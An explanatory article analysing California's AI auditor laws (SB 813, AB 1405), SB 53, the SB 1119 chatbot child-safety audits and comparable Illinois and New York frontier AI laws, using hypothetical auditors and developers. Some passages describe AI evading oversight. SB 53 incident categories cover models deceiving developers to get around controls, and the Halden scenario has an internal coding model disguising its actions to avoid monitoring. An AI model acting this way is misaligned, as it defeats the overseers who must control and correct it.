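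If the company had never had an audit, the man couldn't win under SB 813 just by pointing that out, because Section 8898.4 provides that the law does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". But he could try to use the missing audit alongside other evidence, such as a pile of unread complaints and the fact that the company's main competitors all had audits. The Business Software Alliance predicted that companies would buy audits defensively for this reason. It asked for a clause under which the lack of an audit could not independently establish fault, but the enacted text has none.

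The worry is reasonable but probably somewhat overstated. In an ordinary negligence case, lawyers can already argue about what similar companies do to prevent harm, so a jury might have heard about the competitors' audits even without SB 813. The pressure to get an audit will depend mainly on how common audits become, because the man's argument would fail in a field where no company has one.

Which standards count as "identified" is a more serious uncertainty. The July version of the rule applied to standards the state had "published" and required detailed labels on each one, including the law and the type of AI system it covered. When legislators removed the state's power to write standards, they changed "published" to "identified" and deleted the labels. GovOps must still "identify and consider" existing standards while it writes its criteria, and the working groups are to help with the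 "identification of standards". A court could conclude that a standard counts only if GovOps has formally listed it, or that GovOps need only have considered it. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill named no one to decide this and set no procedure for doing so. GovOps could solve most of the problem by publishing a dated list of identified standards.

Lawyers could also argue about the word "audit". SB 813 defines a covered AI audit but not an audit in general, so a court might hold that Larkfield's usual work, asking a chatbot 600 questions, is a test and falls outside the rule. A judge could still admit the results as ordinary evidence. The rule also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a company that wants the benefit in court could hire any competent auditor that follows an identified standard. That removes one of the more obvious reasons to pay for an IVO.

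## What must an AI auditor do under AB 1405?

AB 1405 applies to auditors that check whether AI companies comply with California law, even if they don't seek state recognition under SB 813. It sets out what these auditors must disclose about themselves, what their reports must contain and which jobs they must refuse. The enacted text is in sections 11549.80 to 11549.86 of the Government Code.

### The registry

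From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering with GovOps. An unregistered firm breaks this rule by advertising covered audits, even if no one hires it, and an unregistered charity breaks it by conducting them for free. The text has no exception for auditors outside California, so a London firm that checks a developer's compliance with SB 53 would apparently have to register too.

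An audit that a developer orders voluntarily can now be a covered AI audit. In 2025 the bill covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but legislators later dropped that condition.

GovOps must give each registered auditor a unique number, which the auditor must display on all advertising for covered AI audits. GovOps also sets the annual fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme but could still be high. In 2025 GovOps estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, including a website, staff and complaint handling. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, enough to deter a small lab.

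The real fee could well be lower, because the estimate also lists the state's General Fund as a funding source. But GovOps made the estimate for an earlier version of the bill, and Senate staff repeated it unchanged in August 2026, even though amendments had by then given GovOps the power to investigate auditors.

Any individual can report a registered auditor's misconduct through GovOps's website. GovOps keeps each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and shares it with other state agencies when they need it for enforcement. It doesn't have to publish the reports, so a company choosing an auditor from the registry will find the auditor's description of itself but may never learn of any complaints.

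### What an auditor files

Larkfield Lab, the hypothetical nonprofit that tests medical chatbots, decides in 2029 to sell compliance audits as well. Its first client is a large developer that wants to know whether it has followed the safety framework it published under SB 53.

AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation. SB 813's list also includes nonprofits and academic institutions, but most of those are corporations, so Larkfield can probably register. To register, Larkfield gives GovOps its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations, and a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words.

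It must also file a standard operating procedure, the most informative item. The procedure has to refer to any standards Larkfield applies and describe the basis for any claims Larkfield makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. If Larkfield claims that its audits catch 95% of skipped safety tests, it has to describe where the figure comes from. An auditor only has to do this for claims it makes, so cautious firms have a reason to make none.

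GovOps publishes all of this, though Larkfield may redact trade secrets from the procedure. When a change makes the published information materially inaccurate or incomplete, Larkfield has 90 days to send an update.

### What goes into the audit report

After each covered AI audit, the auditor must give the auditee a report containing at least:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documents needed to show what they rest on;
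- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, "if appropriate";
- whether the auditee has put in place and followed the internal safety standards and protocols that fall within the audit's scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed AB 1405.

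Larkfield's client promised in its framework to run five tests before each release and to have a named executive read the results. Larkfield finds records of only four tests for the March release. Its report would identify the missing test, include the supporting records, and perhaps suggest that the release software block each release until someone has uploaded all five results.

The developer also declined to let Larkfield interview the executive. AB 1405 doesn't entitle Larkfield to the interview, but it does require Larkfield to report that the interview didn't take place. Readers can then see that Larkfield never confirmed whether the executive read anything. The rule is useful because an auditor that wants to be hired again would be tempted to leave this out.

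AB 1405 doesn't require an overall verdict, so Larkfield can list its findings without declaring whether the developer complied with SB 53. Larkfield must give the report to the developer but doesn't have to give it to anyone else.

Auditors must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If there are none, Larkfield has to rely on its own methods, and the client has to judge those methods from the report and the published procedure.

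### Records and whistleblowers

For at least ten years, an auditor must keep everything it gave the auditee under AB 1405 and any documents needed to show the basis of its results, such as test logs and interview notes. If someone sues the developer in 2036 over harm that began with the March 2029 release, Larkfield should still have these records.

The duty to keep files applies to "a registered AI auditor", so it is unclear whether an auditor that gives up its registration after three years may discard them.

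An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations of AB 1405 to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or GovOps, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation. Suppose Larkfield's director deletes the finding about the missing test to please the client. A programmer on the audit can report this to GovOps, and Larkfield can't use a confidentiality clause in her contract to stop her.

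If the same programmer discovered that the developer had hidden a dangerous capability, but Larkfield had done everything right, AB 1405 would not protect her for reporting it. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. AB 1405 also doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper.

### The ethics rules

The Business Software Alliance, which opposed the bill, complained that AI auditing lacked "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors". The ethics rules in AB 1405 are a first attempt at such a framework. They are about a page long, and most of the difficulty is in applying them.

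An auditor must turn down a covered AI audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie to the auditee that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Suppose the developer once paid Larkfield, an audit lab, for a project in shares that are now worth a fifth of the lab's yearly budget. Larkfield would have to sell the shares or refuse the audit.

Reasonable pay for the audit itself does not count as a prohibited interest. A bonus for a favorable report almost certainly would, although AB 1405, unlike SB 813, does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result. The answer is less clear if Larkfield earns 40% of its income from testing the same developer's chatbots. The statute sets no percentage threshold, so Larkfield has to decide for itself, and GovOps may never consider the question unless someone complains.

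The second rule forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. If Larkfield designed the developer's safety-incident reporting procedure in the spring, it can't audit that procedure in the fall. It could still audit the developer's tests, if that doesn't require judging the reporting procedure.

This rule is in slight tension with the duty to suggest remedies. If the developer adopts Larkfield's suggestion about the release software and hires Larkfield again the next year, Larkfield will be examining a control that it proposed. The rule applies to things the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated", which probably includes a 40-page specification but not a one-sentence suggestion. Auditors who want to be rehired will presumably keep their suggestions short.

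The third rule bars individuals taking part in an audit from seeking, soliciting, negotiating for or accepting a job with the auditee during it. Three weeks into the audit, the developer's head of safety mentions an opening to Larkfield's programmer. If she sends him her résumé that evening, she breaks the rule. He does not break it by mentioning the job, because the rule binds only the auditor's side.

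An auditor can apply for a job at the company she audited as soon as her part in the audit ends, because legislators removed a 12-month waiting period. The ban stops her from negotiating for a job during the audit, but she could still write her findings in March hoping to be hired in April.

The last specific rule covers people who move from an auditee to an auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, the auditee employed that person in a position with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran the developer's pre-release tests until February 2029 can't help Larkfield audit those tests in October, but she can from late February 2030. A colleague who left the developer's sales department on the same day could start at once, because he had no material part in the testing. The rule refers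 to people the auditee "employed", so it may not cover a contractor who did the same work as the engineer.

Auditors must also exercise impartial judgment and make sure each audit team has the necessary skills. Larkfield could meet the skills requirement by adding a security specialist to its team of doctors and programmers. It doesn't have to prove this to anyone before it starts.

GovOps may set further professional standards. If it does so by regulation, it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, so auditors would get a public comment period, which SB 813 does not expressly guarantee.

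### The separate path for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms can satisfy the rules on report contents and ethics by instead following their own profession's rules, which are the California Accountancy Act and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. Accountants from other states can do the same if they have a "practice privilege", which allows out-of-state licensees to practice in California (California Board of Accountancy, 2025).

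Accountants still have to register, pay the fee, file the same information as Larkfield, keep records for ten years and respect their employees' right to report violations. The official digest printed with the bill is misleading because it describes an exemption from some requirements on "reporting information to the agency", but the exemption in the statute concerns the report to the auditee.

The substitute for the ethics rules applies only to attestation or assurance engagements, so an accounting firm that assessed a developer's controls as a consulting job would have to meet AB 1405's own rules. The substitute for the report rules applies only if the report "addresses the subject matter required by this chapter". That could mean the report must cover every item in the list above, which would leave accountants with very little benefit, or it could mean only that the report must deal with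 the controls in question.

AB 1405 also treats accountants on this path as meeting any extra ethics standards that GovOps adopts later. If GovOps decided in 2030 that auditors must wait a year before joining an auditee, the rule would bind Larkfield's staff but not accountants doing the same audit, unless their own profession's rules required the wait.

CalCPA (2026), the state's professional society for accountants, argues that the existing framework "has protected the public interest in financial reporting for generations" and suits new areas just as well. CalCPA's members stand to gain from that view, but it has some merit because the accounting rules are much more detailed than AB 1405's, and a regulator can act against the license of an accountant who breaks them. The rules don't guarantee that an accountant can tell a demanding safety test from an easy one, but the AICPA's code requires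 professional competence, so an honest firm would hire people who can.

The California Board of Accountancy objected to an earlier version of AB 1405. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the board expected inconsistencies in who could perform audits and how, and warned of "overlapping regulatory responsibilities". The final text partly addresses this by dividing the work between GovOps and the board. If GovOps determines that an accountant in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the accountant and the board in writing. The board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings, and any action it took, to GovOps.

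Some overlap remains, and the order is odd because GovOps has to determine that there was a violation before the board investigates whether there was one. GovOps's ordinary power to investigate applies "except as provided" in the provision on accountants, so it isn't clear how much GovOps may investigate first. An accountant may nevertheless have more to lose than Larkfield, because discipline by the board could affect all of the accountant's work, not just AI audits.

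### Enforcement

GovOps may investigate a report alleging that a registered auditor has violated AB 1405. It can obtain the information it reasonably needs, but it doesn't have to act on every report. The statute doesn't expressly provide for routine inspections, so enforcement will depend heavily on reports from clients, rivals and the auditors' own employees.

Suppose someone reports that Larkfield let the former testing engineer work on the October audit. GovOps asks for her employment dates and a list of the people who worked on the audit. If the complaint looks sound, GovOps must give Larkfield written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the violation or contest the removal before taking it off the registry. Larkfield might fix the violation by having someone else redo the engineer's part of the audit, or contest the removal by showing that she had moved to sales two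 years before she left the developer. If neither works, GovOps can remove Larkfield from the registry, and Larkfield may no longer sell covered AI audits.

The statute doesn't set a waiting period before a removed auditor can register again. The auditor might only have to file a new form and pay another fee, so GovOps should address this in its regulations.

GovOps can also refer a violation to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fine, so the Attorney General would have to use another law, most likely California's unfair competition law, which allows suits over business practices that break other statutes.

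AB 1405 sets no penalty for violating its main prohibition, which bars firms from selling covered AI audits without registering. The provisions on misconduct reports, investigation, removal and referral all concern registered auditors, so GovOps can't use removal from the list against a firm that never registered. Nothing prevents GovOps from telling the Attorney General about such a firm.

AB 1405 also must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another law that becomes operative before the chapter's "effective dates". The plural is ambiguous because the statute takes effect before its ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029. If California made some audits compulsory in 2028, the auditors could argue that those audits were exempt from all of AB 1405. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the new law that the auditors must register.

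### How registration and IVO designation fit together

According to CalMatters, an earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The final version doesn't depend on AB 1405, and an auditor can have status under either law without having it under the other.

| | Registration under AB 1405 | IVO designation under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts covered AI audits from 2029 | Nobody |
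| What the applicant provides | Information about itself, with no minimum qualification | Evidence of its competence, methods and independence |
| Charge to the applicant | Annual fee, up to the cost of the scheme | None set |
| Conflicts of interest | Must refuse an audit if a conflict would reasonably be expected to impair independence | GovOps considers whether it identifies and manages conflicts |
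| Pay that depends on the result | No express rule | Forbidden |
| Regular reporting to the state | Updates within 90 days of a material change | Yearly report to GovOps and the Legislature |
| Separate path for accountants | Yes | No |
| Protection for the auditor's own whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Safeguards before removal | Written notice and a chance to cure or contest | Left to GovOps's procedures |

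The two laws define a covered AI audit the same way, as Xinhua noted. But AB 1405 defines an "AI auditor" as anyone who assesses an AI system for someone else, while SB 813 defines it as someone who conducts covered audits for someone else.

The difference matters most to capability evaluators. If Larkfield had kept to its original work of measuring how often chatbots give dangerous advice, it would not need to register, because it would not be assessing a company's internal controls. It could still register, since it would be assessing AI systems for clients, and it could probably become an IVO too.

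It is less certain whether evaluators who test safeguards are covered. A developer might promise in its SB 53 framework to block questions about making nerve agents, then hire an evaluator to spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. The filter is a system "implemented for" an AI model, and the developer arguably needs it to comply with SB 53. But it is unclear whether the testing is an "audit", because neither law defines the word. If the evaluator is hired to measure how dangerous the model is, the work is probably a capability evaluation. If the evaluator is hired to check whether the filter works as the developer promised, the work looks much more like a covered AI audit, even if the evaluator types the same questions.

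An accounting firm needs to register before it offers covered AI audits, whichever ethics rules it follows. It can also apply to become an IVO. SB 813 has no special route for accountants, but GovOps must try to align its criteria with existing audit standards, which should make it easier for them to apply. The firm would still need people who can assess AI risks.

The definition could also cover accountants who don't think of themselves as AI auditors. It sets no minimum size or risk level for the AI system. If a client uses AI to calculate overtime, an accountant who checks that software's controls against California's wage laws may be conducting a covered AI audit. An ordinary audit of the client's financial statements would usually fall outside the definition because it has a different purpose.

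At first reading, neither law seems to apply to a developer's in-house team. The team assesses its own employer's models, so it isn't working for a third party and isn't an AI auditor under either definition. It also couldn't serve as an IVO for its employer, because it would fail SB 813's independence criterion.

But the ban in AB 1405 applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit, and the definition of such an audit doesn't mention outsiders. Read literally, the ban would stop a developer's employees from auditing their own company's compliance with SB 53. Those employees couldn't register, because the registry is for AI auditors. The Assembly's final staff analysis, which CalMatters reprints, describes the bill as requiring a registered auditor for "any audit conducted to assess compliance with state law", with no exception for internal audits.

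Legislators surely did not mean to stop companies from checking themselves, and a court would probably limit the ban to audits done for someone else. GovOps could try to settle this in its regulations. Until it does, a careful developer may prefer to call a self-audit an internal review.

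## Does any AI developer have to be audited?

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an AI developer to have an audit. Section 8898.4 of SB 813 lets a company build, sell and run AI in California without one, and AB 1405 regulates auditors, not the companies that hire them. However, California's SB 1119, signed a day after the auditor bills, requires child safety audits for companion chatbots, and an Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028.

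De Boer's Gadget Review article, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, is correct that the laws don't "audit a single model yet", but it also mentions an AI standards commission that legislators had deleted. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". That may be true for chatbot companies, but frontier developers have no compulsory audits until a year later.

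### What SB 53 requires

Among California's laws, a compulsory audit of frontier developers would fit most naturally in SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York's nearly identical definition. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only a handful of companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

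Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

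The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully report that none did.

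Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

**Incident reports.** Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

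Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

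The Hugging Face break-in may not have met this definition. Nobody reported any injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit, but the agents may have simply done things that nobody was watching for, rather than deceived OpenAI.

A frontier developer may not stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the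 report. Staff in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that could face one.

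### Who checks that developers comply?

SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks but doesn't assign anyone to check that they do. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can investigate and sue. Neither has to inspect a developer's test logs, so both will mostly depend on what the developer, its employees or members of the public tell them.

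Singer and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That seems right, because the duties that rely on trusting developers took effect in January 2026, but the state still has few ways to verify anything a developer has not disclosed.

SB 53 could indirectly produce a binding audit. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. If a developer's framework says an outside firm will audit its compliance every spring, the developer must have the audit, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. But the framework could lawfully say instead that the developer will consult outsiders when it sees fit. A developer that does promise an audit can later remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change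 and a justification. Cautious lawyers will presumably advise against making the promise at all.

### The audit that Newsom vetoed

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

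An audit under SB 1047 would also have covered more than the promises the developer had chosen to make, because the bill itself imposed safety duties, such as being able to shut a model down completely.

Newsom's main stated objection was to strict standards based on a model's size, not to auditing. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses size to decide which developers it covers, but it includes neither the strict standards nor the audit. The state's November 2026 recommendations have reopened the question of whether he would now accept a compulsory audit.

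### Child safety audits for chatbots

California's clearest audit requirement is in a law about children, SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which can carry on a continuing, humanlike relationship with a user. SB 1119 became law on 10 September, the same day Newsom signed a package of online child-safety bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

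An earlier law, SB 243 of 2025, requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, SB 1119 also requires operators to assess and document the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. Operators must submit to independent audits of their compliance as well, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

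The auditor must report whether the operator has adopted policies to comply with the law and followed them. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, whereas AB 1405 requires only a signed statement. A false certification could be a crime, so auditors have a strong reason not to certify things they haven't checked.

The Attorney General can obtain an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required auditors to send the Attorney General every report within 90 days, and the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary. Under the final version, the state may not learn of a bad audit unless it already suspects a problem for some other reason. Public prosecutors, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf can sue operators for violations. An unfavorable audit could be important evidence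 in such a case.

A child safety audit is almost certainly a covered AI audit. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* defines it as an independent auditor's examination of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a companion chatbot needs to comply with Adam's Law. AB 1405 defines a covered audit in nearly the same words, but for any AI system and any state law, so auditors who do this work will apparently have to register from 2029.

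AB 1405 exempts audits that earlier laws require, but it is unclear which date determines whether a law is earlier. The main duties in SB 1119 begin in July 2027, after AB 1405 takes effect but before its ban on unregistered auditors starts. If the ban's start date is the cutoff, chatbot auditors could argue that they never have to register.

That would be odd, since legislators passed the two bills in the same session with matching definitions, and these audits may be the registry's first steady source of business. A court would probably prefer the reading that requires registration, but GovOps should resolve this in its regulations well before 2029.

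SB 1119 applies to whoever operates the chatbot. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on a large developer's model, the small company needs the audit. The large developer needs one only if it operates a companion chatbot itself.

### Other California audits

Several other California rules involve audits, but none is mainly about AI.

Data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, must have an independent audit every three years starting in 2028, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The audit checks whether a broker complies with the state's data broker law, including its rules on deleting people's data. It would not normally count as a covered AI audit, but it might if the broker used AI to match deletion requests to its records and the auditor examined the controls on that software.

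The state's privacy agency also requires yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk. The largest must finish their first audit by April 2028. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee, so these aren't necessarily third-party audits. They examine a company's whole security program, and only some of that work might count as a covered AI audit. An outside auditor who tests the access controls on a customer database isn't conducting one, but an outside auditor who tests the controls on an AI model that handles customer data may be.

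The agency's rules on automated decisions don't require an outside audit. From 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must notify people and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses must also assess the risks of certain uses, but they can do this themselves. If a business chose to hire an outsider to check whether its use of AI complied with these rules, that would probably still be a covered AI audit.

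Newsom signed another group of AI bills on 30 September. The summaries in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describe human review of firings, limits on workplace surveillance and reasonable steps against bias in medical software, but do not mention outside audits. The law firm Wiley's overview of the session, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, lists only SB 813 and AB 1405 under audits and oversight. The chatbot law requires audits and those two laws do not, so the list could easily mislead readers.

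### Illinois and New York

Illinois has the audit requirement that SB 53 lacks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Much of the law closely follows SB 53, including its definitions of "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" and the ten topics a developer's framework must cover. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the notable difference from California and New York law.

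Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, report on internal risks and avoid misleading statements. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

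The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In its report, the auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

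The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Illinois requires audits but doesn't register or approve auditors. California will do both, but doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The two approaches would work better together, because a developer in Illinois currently decides for itself whether its auditor is competent, at least until the Attorney General objects.

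The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closer to SB 53 and does not require an audit. Legislators rewrote it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frameworks that describe "in detail" how a developer handles the same ten topics, and incident reports within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The act has no whistleblower section.

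JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* states that the RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, document, and audit" their safety protocols, but that requirement comes from text that legislators replaced. The new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but this probably doesn't let it make developers hire auditors.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
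|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| Who must publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who must report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, within 15 days | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | All frontier developers, within 72 hours |
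| Who must have an outside audit | Nobody | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Could one audit serve several states?

The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A developer could reasonably hope to satisfy all three with one framework and one audit. SB 813 seems to help with this, since it directs GovOps to avoid duplicate work by accepting existing audits where practicable.

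The clause covers only "the requirements of this section", and that section is about how auditors become IVOs. An auditor could submit its Illinois work to help show GovOps that it is competent. Developers don't need to submit an Illinois audit, because California doesn't require them to be audited.

An Illinois audit could still help a developer in California in two ways. If GovOps identifies the standard the auditor followed, SB 813 makes the audit relevant evidence when someone sues the developer in California over harm caused by its AI. If California later requires audits, GovOps will already have some practice judging which outside work is good enough, though legislators would need to write a similar clause for developers into the new law.

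One of several obstacles to a single audit is that Illinois recognizes only federal substitutes. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a designated federal rule, but only if that rule requires comparable independent audits. The Illinois law has no equivalent provision for other states' laws, so a future California audit would not automatically count in Illinois.

The required reports also differ. An Illinois report must list the people who worked on the audit and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A report under AB 1405 must identify gaps in the evidence and, where appropriate, suggest remedies. An auditor could easily meet both sets of requirements in one document, though it would be long and tedious to write.

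The two states' record-keeping rules are harder to reconcile. Illinois lets a developer restrict auditors from taking notes, or from copying or keeping its documents, when this protects trade secrets or security. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep, for ten years, whatever is necessary to show the basis of its results. An auditor that read crucial test logs on the developer's premises but kept no notes or copies may be unable to comply. It would have to negotiate better terms before starting, or perhaps arrange for the developer to store a sealed copy that the auditor controls.

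It is also uncertain when AB 1405 applies to an Illinois audit. A covered AI audit concerns compliance with "state law", which in a California statute almost certainly means California law, so an auditor that checks only compliance with the Illinois act would not need to register in California. But the developer will probably use the same framework in both states, and SB 53 also requires it to follow that framework. If the developer asks for even one paragraph on SB 53, the audit becomes a covered AI audit. Some auditors may leave California out of their reports to avoid this.

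### A large developer in 2028

Halden is a hypothetical AI company in San Francisco. It had $3 billion in revenue in 2027, and people in both California and Illinois use its frontier models.

In January 2028, Halden renews its disclosure statement in Illinois and pays its share of the cost of running the state's law. Illinois's framework requirement takes effect the same month. Halden can use the framework it has had in California since 2026, because the ten required topics are the same.

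Halden releases a new model in March. One transparency report can satisfy both California and Illinois if the risk summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires. Every three months, Halden also sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency management agency.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, 5 June, Halden's engineers establish that a model used for internal coding has been disguising its actions to avoid the company's monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Halden must report this to Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's deadline is 20 June, but Halden would be unwise to delay that report once it has told Illinois.

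Halden also has to hire an auditor in 2028 under the Illinois law. California's ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029, so the auditor doesn't need to be on the state's registry. The auditor finds that Halden committed in its framework to test its defenses against model theft every quarter, but that the security team skipped the summer test while dealing with the June incident. The auditor judges this a material deviation and includes Halden's explanation in the report.

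Halden receives the report on 10 November and has until 10 December to publish the summary and a redacted copy. It could try to cite cybersecurity as a reason to redact the passage about the missed test. That would be hard to justify if the passage revealed only that the test didn't happen and not how Halden protects its models.

Illinois's Attorney General can now seek a penalty because Halden didn't follow its framework. California's Attorney General can read the same report on Halden's website and sue under SB 53 for the same missed test. The audit required by Illinois would then give California the evidence it has no regular way to collect under SB 53. This depends on Halden using one framework for both states. It could write a weaker one for Illinois to give the auditor less to check, but both would be public, so anyone could compare them.

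If Halden also operates a companion chatbot in California, it needs a child safety audit as well. It could hire the same firm for both audits, but the Illinois audit would not replace the California one, because it checks how Halden manages catastrophic risks, not how its chatbot treats children.

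## How did the bills change before they passed?

SB 813 began as a plan to let private organizations certify AI products and to protect the makers of certified products from many lawsuits. Newsom signed a version without the certification or the legal protection. AB 1405 began as a plan to list auditors for audits that no California law yet required, but it expanded to cover anyone who sells audits of whether AI complies with state law.

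### Regulatory markets

SB 813 is based largely on ideas from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who first described "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the idea in more detail. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't turn general aims into technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. They say AI companies can write such rules quickly enough, but that this leaves unelected people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

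Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, develop methods to achieve it, and the government licenses those whose methods work. Every carmaker must hire a licensed regulator, though it can switch to a cheaper one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they don't compete on leniency, because a regulator that misses the target risks losing its license.

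They also apply the idea to frontier models and biological weapons. The government would announce a deadline for every developer to have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license only firms whose tests gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more.

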